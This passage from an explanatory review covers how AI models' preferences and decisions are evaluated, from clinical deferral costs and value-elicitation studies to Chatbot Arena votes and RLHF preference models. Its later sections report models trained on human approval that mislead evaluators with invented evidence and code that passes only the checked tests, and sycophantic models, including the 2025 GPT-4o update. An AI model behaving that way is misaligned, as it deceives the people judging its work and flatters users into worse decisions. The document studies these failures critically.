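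The −0.26 was a surprise, because correcting a wrong probability should have helped most where the probability was most harmful. The reason seems to be that the models also became much more likely to make a diagnosis once the prompt included a probability. Suppose the model in our example now defers only between 10% and 20%, instead of between 5% and 60%. The same arithmetic now makes deferring as bad as 0.8 false alarms, twice the earlier figure, while a missed case is still as bad as eight. In trying to correct a belief, the user has also changed how the model trades off deferral against error. Something similar happened when the researchers supplied the model's own estimate, so new information cannot be the whole explanation.

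Part of the change in the model's "preferences" could come from one word in the formatting instructions. In all the prompts, the model first said whether it could make a decision, and "No" counted as deferral. The original prompt ended with a sample answer saying that the model could not decide, while the sample answer in the prompts with a probability or a cost table said that it could. Language models often imitate examples, and running the original prompt with the other sample answer would be an easy way to test whether that happened here.

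Results from smaller models make the worry more serious. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of openly available models on factual questions. The prompt set a threshold $t$ and gave a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. An analyst who inferred the models' preferences from these choices would conclude that the added line had greatly increased their aversion to error and that the threshold had hardly any effect.

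Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked only whether to submit it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. These models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and Moon notes that four frontier models in earlier work did abstain more as the threshold rose. But a user who tests a new prompt by checking whether the model has become more cautious could easily make our analyst's mistake. Trying at least two different sets of costs in otherwise identical prompts is safer.

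### Asking models what they value

Researchers studying what language models value have often asked about outcomes directly, without any decision under uncertainty. In the best-known example, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to reply "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel any bias towards one letter.

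They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model picks the better outcome about 92% of the time.

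The fit improved with model size. The largest models produced circular preferences ($x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, but $z$ over $x$) in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. They also asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

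The most quoted result in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) concerns exchange rates between lives. The researchers varied the number of people saved in each country, fitted the curve $U(N) = a\ln N + b$ for each, and looked for numbers with equal utility. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate is $\exp\big((b_2-b_1)/a\big)$, which is very sensitive to $a$. A gap of 1.15 between the two values of $b$ gives a rate of 10 when $a$ is 0.5, but only 1.8 when $a$ is 2. If a model's choices depended little on the numbers, $a$ would be small, and its exchange rates would seem extreme even if it favoured one country only mildly. The rates are therefore better evidence of which country a model favours than of how strongly it does so.

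Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly one of stated preference, since the models say which outcome they prefer and nothing follows from the answer. In the clinical tasks, the costs come from diagnoses, and the models never have to say what they value. (Nothing happened to any patient there either, so "revealed" is a matter of degree.)

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the general principles a model endorsed with its choices in specific situations. They wrote 23 general questions and paraphrased each one ten times to measure how often a model endorsed a principle, then counted how often it followed that principle in concrete scenarios. A model that endorsed a principle in nine of ten paraphrases and followed it in half of the scenarios would have a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

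One of these deviations concerned bonuses. GPT-4.1 answered that employees' pay should reflect their contribution. When a colleague who had contributed slightly less demanded an equal bonus, the model chose self-interest as the explanation. When the prompt said that "you" had contributed less, it chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure. Other deviations are less clearly inconsistent. The model answered that it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it steered a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the last choice as a departure from its principle, but the general question was about sacrificing one life, and many people would give the same three answers.

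Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused to take a side on 84% of the general questions, even though it was prompted to choose, so the researchers left it out of the comparison. Excluding such models is common, but it hides how much the result depends on forcing an answer.

### What happens when "it depends" is an option

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested that dependence on 24 models. They asked each model to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, two at a time and in the abstract. They also gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served different values, and ranked the values by how often they won. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

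When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and dropped those answers before ranking. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, and most other models' correlations rose too. When the models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

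The rise occurs because letting a model abstain removes much of the noise that forced choices add to its ranking. A model may strongly favour truthfulness over creativity but have no view on most other pairs. When the prompt forces it to choose anyway, its answers on those pairs may depend on the wording or the order, yet they count as much in the ranking as its consistent choice of truthfulness. In the dilemmas, however, some models abstained almost every time, which left too few choices to rank the 16 values. A correlation near zero then doesn't show that a model acts against its values, because the remaining choices provide very little evidence about its values or its actions.

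Which of the three formats is appropriate depends on whether the system must act. Forced choices suit one that must, such as a system that routes insurance claims. If a system can hand a case to a person, leaving out its abstentions would misrepresent its behaviour. The clinical study handles this better by treating deferral as a third action with its own penalty. The format also affected whether more capable models had a smaller gap. The correlation between a model's capability and the agreement of its rankings was 0.58 across 16 models when abstention was allowed in the abstract questions only, but −0.2, which could easily be chance, when all choices were forced.

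Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. A few models then followed the ranking more closely, but many, including all the Claude models, followed it less closely. Earlier work they cite found a gain of about 23% with three values and 4% with six, so long lists of priorities may be harder to apply than a cost table with three numbers.

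### Where the inference can go wrong

The inferred costs depend on the reported probabilities, which could be wrong. To test how much this matters, the clinical researchers added random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, and the typical cost ratio changed by at most 2.5%. Asking for each probability five times and averaging the answers changed the ratios by less than 2%. When the researchers asked for probabilities with the costs already in the prompt, the typical ratio of missed cases to false alarms changed by 0.12 to 0.20 for three of the model settings and by 0.59 for Llama. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides some outside support. It found that stated confidence helped to predict when four models would abstain, even after accounting for a separate measure of confidence.

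These checks work well against random error, which tends to cancel out over many patients, but not against consistent bias. If a model always reports half of the probability it acts on, for example, averaging five reports leaves that bias in place.

Constant deferral is a more basic problem. With the original prompt, some models deferred almost every time in some tasks, and the inferred cost of deferral was close to zero. Suppose every patient has a risk between 20% and 80%, and the model defers on all of them. Any deferral cost below 0.2 false alarms fits these decisions perfectly, whether a missed case is as bad as one false alarm or nine, so the decisions give no information about this ratio, which is what the hospital most wants to know.

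Such a model also gets an excellent consistency score. On the diabetes task, the inferred costs matched 98.6% of the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while its self-reported costs matched none. This would be expected if the model nearly always deferred but its stated costs implied that it should decide. Constant deferral might also explain some of the stability in the robustness checks, because changing the probabilities has little effect on a model whose decisions hardly depend on them. Evaluators should report both the consistency score and how often the model chose its most common action. They should also include patients with very high and very low risks, for whom deferring makes little sense.

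Mistakes in reasoning can also distort the inferred costs. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied games in which players share a resource or pay into a common fund. A player that takes too much may be selfish, or may not have thought beyond the current round. An analyst who assumes perfect planning will see both as selfish. They therefore estimated preferences together with other tendencies, including how much the model discounts the future, how often it plans only one step ahead and how often it repeats its last move. This predicted new choices better than assuming optimal play. The logit formula for the clinical tasks allows for random slips, but a model that regularly made arithmetic errors in the same direction would appear to have unusual costs.

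### Preferences, or a summary of past choices

Even if a set of preferences fits a model's choices perfectly, it remains an open question whether the model has preferences. One philosophical view, which *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* takes from Goldstein and Lederman, is that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. On this view, having preferences requires nothing beyond this predictive success, so the useful question is how wide a range of situations the predictions hold in.

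In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that the preferences inferred from models' choices did not detectably affect the quality of their work. They fitted utilities to seven models by the method of Mazeika and colleagues, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Language-model judges that couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

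The models had room to improve, since an instruction stressing how important it was to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. Prizes that would fund something harmful made the work worse, so the models did not ignore the prize altogether. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model elsewhere. A null result might instead reflect training in professional habits, because a good assistant should write equally well whoever benefits. Even then, the fitted utilities would fail to predict an important kind of behaviour.

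Other evidence suggests that inferred preferences do carry over between similar decisions. Abels and colleagues found that models fitted to choices in one game helped predict choices in the others, while preferences measured with standard questionnaires and tasks from economics did not consistently help. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the fitted utilities from a network's internal activity, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models. This makes it less likely that the utilities are only an artefact of curve fitting, although a network can contain information that doesn't affect its choices.

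The numbers that models give on a user's behalf can be less consistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a described person would pay for various items. If she would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, she should accept about $20 to swap the first for the second. The models' answers were so inconsistent in this way that no single utility function could represent them faithfully. An agent built on such numbers may behave differently depending on which question its developers asked the model.

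A summary of behaviour may be enough for the hospital, which needs to know how the model will treat its next thousand patients. Costs inferred from similar patients with the same prompt should be a reasonable guide. If somebody rewrites the prompt, adds a risk score to it or moves the model to another department, those costs become a poor guide and the hospital should infer them again.

### Accuracy and a user's costs

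Doing well on medical benchmarks doesn't show that a model follows a hospital's weighting of missed cases against false alarms, because following it can lower accuracy. Suppose that, in the earlier group of 1,000 people, a model treats only the 100 with a 50% risk, however the user weighs the two errors. For a user who counts a missed case as three false alarms, the threshold for treatment is 25% and this is the best policy. For a user who counts it as nine, the model should also treat the 240 people with a 16.7% risk, although doing so lowers accuracy from 90% to 74%. A benchmark that scored only accuracy would therefore rank this model above one that adjusted to the second user's weighting.

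Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, compared accuracy with a cost-sensitive score for 20 models. Half of their 15,000 questions had no proper answer, for example because information was missing. A correct answer or a justified refusal earned 1 point, and a needless refusal lost 2. A wrong answer lost $L$, which depended on how much harm the error could do. If the question is answerable and the model's answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, it should answer when

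$$p \ge \frac{L-2}{1+L}$$

so an error that costs 10 requires a confidence of about 73%, while one that costs 2 is always worth risking.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, and the older GPT-5 answered 60.8%. But GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 62.4% of the questions it should have refused, while GPT-5 refused 79.6%. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score was slightly lower, at 0.730 compared with 0.735. Letting models reason before answering had a similar effect. Reasoning raised MiMo V2.5's accuracy on answerable questions from 60.5% to 73.7% but lowered its overall score from 0.748 to 0.691, because the model also answered many more of the questions it should have refused.

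These rankings depend on some debatable choices. Half of the benchmark's questions are unanswerable, a larger share than few users would match, and a more ordinary mix would favour the models that answer more. Language models also set the penalties, by picking the most and least harmful errors from sets of four questions, and humans checked a sample. So the benchmark shows how well a model's usual caution suits one set of penalties. A hospital with its own ratio of penalties would have to state it, change it and see whether the model's decisions change too.

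## Judging outputs by human preference

A hospital can specify how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, but nobody has a comparable scale for mistakes in drafting a contract or advising someone who has fallen out with a friend. For open-ended work like this, developers usually show people two answers and ask which is better. These votes express preferences between the outputs, not between their consequences.

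### From votes to a score

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, lets anyone type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that had faced strong opponents, so the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Freedman and colleagues applied to kidney patients. For this purpose it is easier to work with logarithms. Each system $i$ has a strength $\theta_i$, and

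$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}, \qquad \theta_i-\theta_j = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A system that wins 64% of its votes against another is therefore ahead by ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.575. On the Elo scale used in chess, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, this lead is 100 points. With many systems, a computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

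Not every pair of systems has to be compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the rating model predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. This prediction is reliable only if differences in strength add up across pairs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, lists this among the method's assumptions, along with an unbiased sample of comparisons and a chain of comparisons linking every system to every other.

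Strengths are also purely relative. If every system recommends the wrong treatment, one of them still comes first.

### From votes to a training target

Votes take time to collect, so developers train a preference model to predict them. This is usually a language model that someone has altered to produce a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. For each recorded vote in favour of $y^+$ over $y^-$, training adjusts the network to reduce

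$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to answers instead of systems. If two answers' scores differ by 0.575, the model predicts that 64% of voters would choose the higher-scoring one. Unlike a table of strengths, the model can score an answer that nobody has voted on.

A developer can use these scores to judge finished systems, and can also train a new system to obtain high ones. The system writes answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more common. (Many automated judges skip the votes altogether. They are ordinary language models that receive two answers and an instruction to pick the better one.)

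Training a system to raise its preference score can turn a weak tendency in the votes into a rule. Suppose that voters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 64% of the time. An accurate preference model will score the longer answer 0.575 higher. A system that always produces the higher-scoring answer will then write the longer one every time, although 36% of the votes favoured the shorter one.

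*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three easily confused quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and whether the preference model predicts approval. Training directly raises only the predicted approval, so researchers have to measure whether actual approval and correctness also rise.

### What a win rate leaves out

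Suppose that systems A and B each advise the same 100 people. A's advice is better by one unit of value for 90 of them and worse by 50 units for the other ten. If everyone votes for the advice that is better for them, A wins 90% of the votes and leads B in strength by 2.2. But the 90 people gain 90 units in total and the other ten lose 500, so the group would be 410 units worse off with A than with B.

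None of the voters made a mistake, but the vote total doesn't reflect the loss because each vote counts the same, however much was at stake.

Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, similarly distinguishes between counting how often a model gives the preferred answer the higher score and averaging the margin between the two scores. Counting is statistically stable but discards the strength of each preference, while averages are sensitive to extreme cases and need more data. By the bound Li uses, 738 independent comparisons are enough to estimate a win rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. For our two systems, where the difference in a single case can be anything from +1 to −50, the same bound requires about 4,800 cases to estimate the average difference to within one unit. The bound is conservative, but a small sample could easily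 miss the cases that matter most. An evaluator can reduce this problem by including high-stakes cases and weighting them by how serious the errors are, using values that someone set beforehand.

### Who votes, and when

Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions, so they know what they were asking for. But someone who asks about a lump in her neck probably can't tell which of two confident answers is right. Professional raters know more, though they often have only a few minutes and no stake in the result. The same limits apply to people who score driving manoeuvres and to clinicians who say whether they approve of a decision aid.

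Most votes also come before any consequences, so these voters can't mark down a good decision for bad luck, as Baron and Hershey's students did. But they have to predict what each answer would lead to, and people who need advice may not be able to do that well.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how systems perform in long tasks with real consequences. It bases this on the audit by Singh and colleagues, which supports only part of the conclusion because it is mostly about companies gaming the rankings. Other studies have tested more directly whether users vote for the better answers.

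### The case for comparing answers

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* on 30 tasks typical of large US law firms, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or telling a client what it may not do before a merger closes. Claude Opus 4.6 did each task at three levels, following instructions that called for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and judgment.

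The researchers then recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The lawyers alternated between two methods from task to task: comparing the three texts two at a time, and scoring each text against a rubric, a list of points that legal experts had written for the task. For each task, the researchers pooled the answers and checked whether they put the three levels in the intended order. The average rank correlation with that order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, while scoring one text took 4.7.

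Individual judgments differed much less. Lawyers chose the text with the higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, and rubric scores favored it in 54.2%, counting ties as half. Pooling votes explains most of the contrast. There were about 17 votes on each pair of levels in each task, and if each vote has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling more rubric scores helps only if the rubric gives points for the right things. On single rubric points, about three-quarters of the comparisons between levels were ties.

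Length complicates the result, because the text with the higher intended quality was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. The lawyers can't have just been choosing the longer text, or they would have matched the intended order almost every time. To see how much length mattered, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker text in some pairs to make it longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers then made 300 comparisons with these new texts. They preferred the excellent text 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before.

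Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length by assuming that being longer helps the excellent text exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ the effect of everything else, then

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

which gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. On this estimate, length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' original preference, and an excellent text would win 57% of votes against a weaker one of equal length. The remaining share is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6% to 57%. Nor is $L$ purely a bias. A longer memo may contain more useful analysis, and the rewritten texts may have been better as well as longer.

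The study therefore gives good evidence that pooled comparisons can recover the intended ranking of texts when a model is told to write some better than others. It gives much less evidence about decisions, because no client acted on any of the texts. Yang and colleagues had a sound reason not to use court results, since a strong brief can lose on bad facts. But without a measure of consequences, we don't know whether clients would do better with the advice that lawyers prefer.

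The instructions also raised or lowered all six qualities together, and the researchers tried uneven mixtures only with automated judges, not with lawyers. An evaluator of decisions would worry about a memo that is more thorough and better argued but overlooks the one clause that makes the deal fail. A rubric could at least include an item for that clause, and a client could see afterwards what the memo had missed.

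The evidence for comparisons is stronger where questions have known answers. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked between 10 and 27 systems on each of five benchmarks. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions so systems had to write their own answers. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, then chose the better answer in each pair without seeing the correct one. On four of the benchmarks, the resulting ranking differed from the ranking by accuracy on only 6% to 9% of pairs of systems.

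On the fifth, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, the judge answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly. It still put only 20% of pairs in the wrong order when comparing answers. When it marked each answer right or wrong separately, the figure was 38%. Comparing answers worked better than marking them separately for three of the four weak judges tested.

But accuracy doesn't measure how bad each error is, so a ranking that reproduces it may still put the most harmful system at the top. Remeli and Hardt also note that they didn't test systems trained specifically to win comparisons.

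### When votes are a poor measure

Votes may fail to reflect what voters want, or they may accurately reflect a preference for advice that leaves people worse off. More careful voting should help with the first problem but may do little about the second.

Automated judges show how irrelevant features can affect measurements of preference. In 58% of Remeli and Hardt's pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to rely on something other than correctness. One such feature was repetition: judges penalised systems that failed to stop after their final answer and repeated themselves. In an experiment on 500 pairs, a judge chose answer A 65% of the time. When the researchers added three copies of the question and answer to the end of A, the judge chose A only 29% of the time. When they added them to B instead, it chose A 81% of the time. Repetition made no clear difference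 when exactly one answer was right.

This habit improved the rankings because less accurate systems repeated themselves more. It would stop helping if a developer trained a system on the judge's choices, since the system could then win more comparisons by learning to stop on time, without getting more questions right.

Analysts can correct for features like these by adding them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

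$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ describes how the two answers differ in features such as length and number of headings, and $\mathbf{w}$ is the effect of each feature on the vote. Remeli and Hardt found that correcting for length, formatting and a judge's preference for its own family of models changed the rankings only slightly. In the lawyers' comparisons, length and intended quality almost always went together, so such a correction could hardly have separated their effects.

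Companies can also game the voting. Singh and colleagues examined about two million comparisons on Chatbot Arena and found that a few companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To see how much scores can differ by chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

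Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. With errors of that size, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points above its true strength on average. Real variants differ, so the published score of the variant a company picks may reflect a real gain in voter preference as well as luck.

Voters' prompts are also valuable because companies can train on them. The audit estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models had received 30% between them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

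Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operator, LMArena (now called Arena), thanked them and promised improvements but disputed some of their claims. It said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for users. Under its rules as of April 2026, Arena marks an unreleased model's score as preliminary. The model's developer must also give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days and publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks of the score. These rules make it harder to advertise a score for a model that nobody can use, but they don't by themselves stop a company from testing many versions and releasing the one with the luckiest score.

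Even without any gaming, training a model on human approval can make its answers mislead people who are trying to judge correctly. Wen and colleagues trained small language models (7 billion parameters) and had people judge their answers before and after training. In one task, evaluators saw the model's answer to a question about a passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, which would take perhaps 15 minutes to read. In the other task, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct judgments.

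| Task and training target | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, model of Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Passages, model of judgments on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The answers were barely more correct after training, and the models defended wrong ones with selective or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests while failing others. The researchers had chosen the two easiest tests as the training target because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

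These models were small even for 2024, and three minutes is a tight limit. But the evaluators wanted correct answers and lost money when they approved wrong ones, and their approval was still a bad measure of whether an answer was correct.

### When people prefer the worse advice

People may also like an answer because it tells them they have done nothing wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users, flatter them or validate them too much.

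The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the user in 51% of 2,000 cases from a Reddit forum in which people had asked whether they behaved badly and the community had decided that they had. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. When users made general requests for advice, people endorsed the user in 39% of replies, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher.

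The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate in the Reddit cases was zero and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. For the general questions and the harmful acts, the rates leave out replies that took no clear position. The median model gave only 885 clear verdicts on the 3,027 general questions, so the figures don't mean that most of its answers were flattery.

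Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum in which the community had blamed the person asking. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One of these experiments (804 people) also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other (801 people) varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model in an eight-turn chat. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who got endorsement and people who got criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

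| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

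In the live chats, endorsement raised people's belief that they were right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 10%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

Changing a reply's tone or supposed author did not significantly change these effects. People rated a reply lower when they believed it came from an AI, but it changed their judgment just as much. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated the endorsing and critical models as equally objective, perhaps because the models' replies rarely stated outright that the user was right. For example, one user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that this was unconventional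 but seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The endorsing replies in the experiments were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

These experiments had no neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of each effect came from flattery and how much from criticism. Each participant also dealt with only one kind of adviser, so the study compares ratings, not direct votes between advisers. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

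The live chats are more realistic, but nobody established who had been at fault in them. Someone whose friend really had treated her badly might be right to become more certain and less apologetic. The imagined disputes had a standard, the community's verdict, but it reflects the norms of one website. Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used judgments from paid online workers as the baseline for the models.

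Even with these limits, the results suggest that measuring ratings more accurately would not be enough, because a preference model that predicted these participants' ratings perfectly would still score the endorsing reply higher. Indifference can't explain the ratings either, since the participants had a stake in their own conflicts. Many of them might have said beforehand that keeping a friend mattered more to them than feeling justified. If so, they gave the higher rating to the reply that made the outcome they preferred less likely. The friend who receives no apology is also harmed, and the ratings don't include that friend's judgment.

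### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had encountered this problem in practice a year earlier. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, so the clicks were probably only part of the cause.

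The GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone. No test before release measured sycophancy, and nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it. OpenAI had to choose between the users' votes and the testers' impressions, and it released the update. It began withdrawing the update three days later and has since called the release a mistake. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

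OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and add an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback. The *Science* study still found sycophancy in all the models it tested, but these included GPT-4o and others that companies have since replaced, so the rates it found may not apply to current models. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will solve the problem, because users return to models that flatter them. They suggest that regulators could require behavioural audits before release.

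There may also be simple ways to reduce sycophancy. Stanford reports that Cheng's team made models more critical by telling them to begin their answers with "wait a minute". But a good adviser has to tell which users are in the wrong, and a model that criticised everyone would fail those who were in the right.

### Expert, informed and delayed votes

Defenders of preference ratings can reply that developers have been asking the wrong people, or asking them too soon. There is some evidence that better ratings narrow the gap between human preference and decision quality.

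OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem that its users' votes hadn't revealed, which supports giving expert judgments more weight. But the testers didn't identify the problem clearly, and the lawyers' comparisons show that experienced professionals can also be strongly influenced by an output's length. In that study, the advantage of comparisons over rubrics was smallest among the most senior lawyers.

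More time and information should help people check what they are voting on. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' passage questions, so careful readers could apparently settle questions that hurried ones got wrong. Repetition also stopped affecting Remeli and Hardt's automated judge when only one of the answers was right. However, one of Wen and colleagues' preference models was trained on people's judgments of arguments made without a time limit, and the system trained on that model still raised evaluators' error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%. A preference model can have weaknesses that the people it learned from didn't have, and a system trained on it can exploit them.

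The kind of information also matters. Telling people that an AI had written the advice did not protect them from it. An account of the dispute from the other person's side might do more, though Cheng and colleagues did not test this. For the patient with a 30% risk, an evaluator could print the expected losses of 0.7 and 2.7 beside the two answers, and most voters would presumably choose the test. But an evaluator who had those figures could already compare the answers and would have little need for the vote.

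The evidence on delayed votes is the most limited. OpenAI recognised its mistake after two days of wider use, partly from user feedback, which suggests that even a short delay can reveal problems. The audit of Twitter described earlier found that people's considered answers differed from their clicks, although those answers were also biased. A direct test would be to go back to people like Cheng's participants a month later and ask both sides of the conflict how things had gone.

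Waiting would also let luck affect the ratings again. Someone who followed good advice to apologise might rate it lower because her friend still refused to speak to her. With enough people, such accidents would tend to average out. But each person could report what happened after only one reply, so nobody would know how her friendship would have gone after the other.

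## Estimating the consequences of decisions from past records

Hospital and court records show what happened after a decision, but not what would have happened after a different one. To judge whether a network would have decided better than the people who made the recorded decisions, an evaluator has to estimate those missing outcomes. A randomised trial avoids most of this difficulty, but few hospitals would try a new policy on patients without some evidence that it might help, and that evidence usually has to come from records.

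### Missing outcomes and misleading ones

If a judge jails a defendant until his trial, nobody can see whether he would have come back to court on his own. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses this example to explain the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine whether an outcome can be observed. The problem arises wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out.

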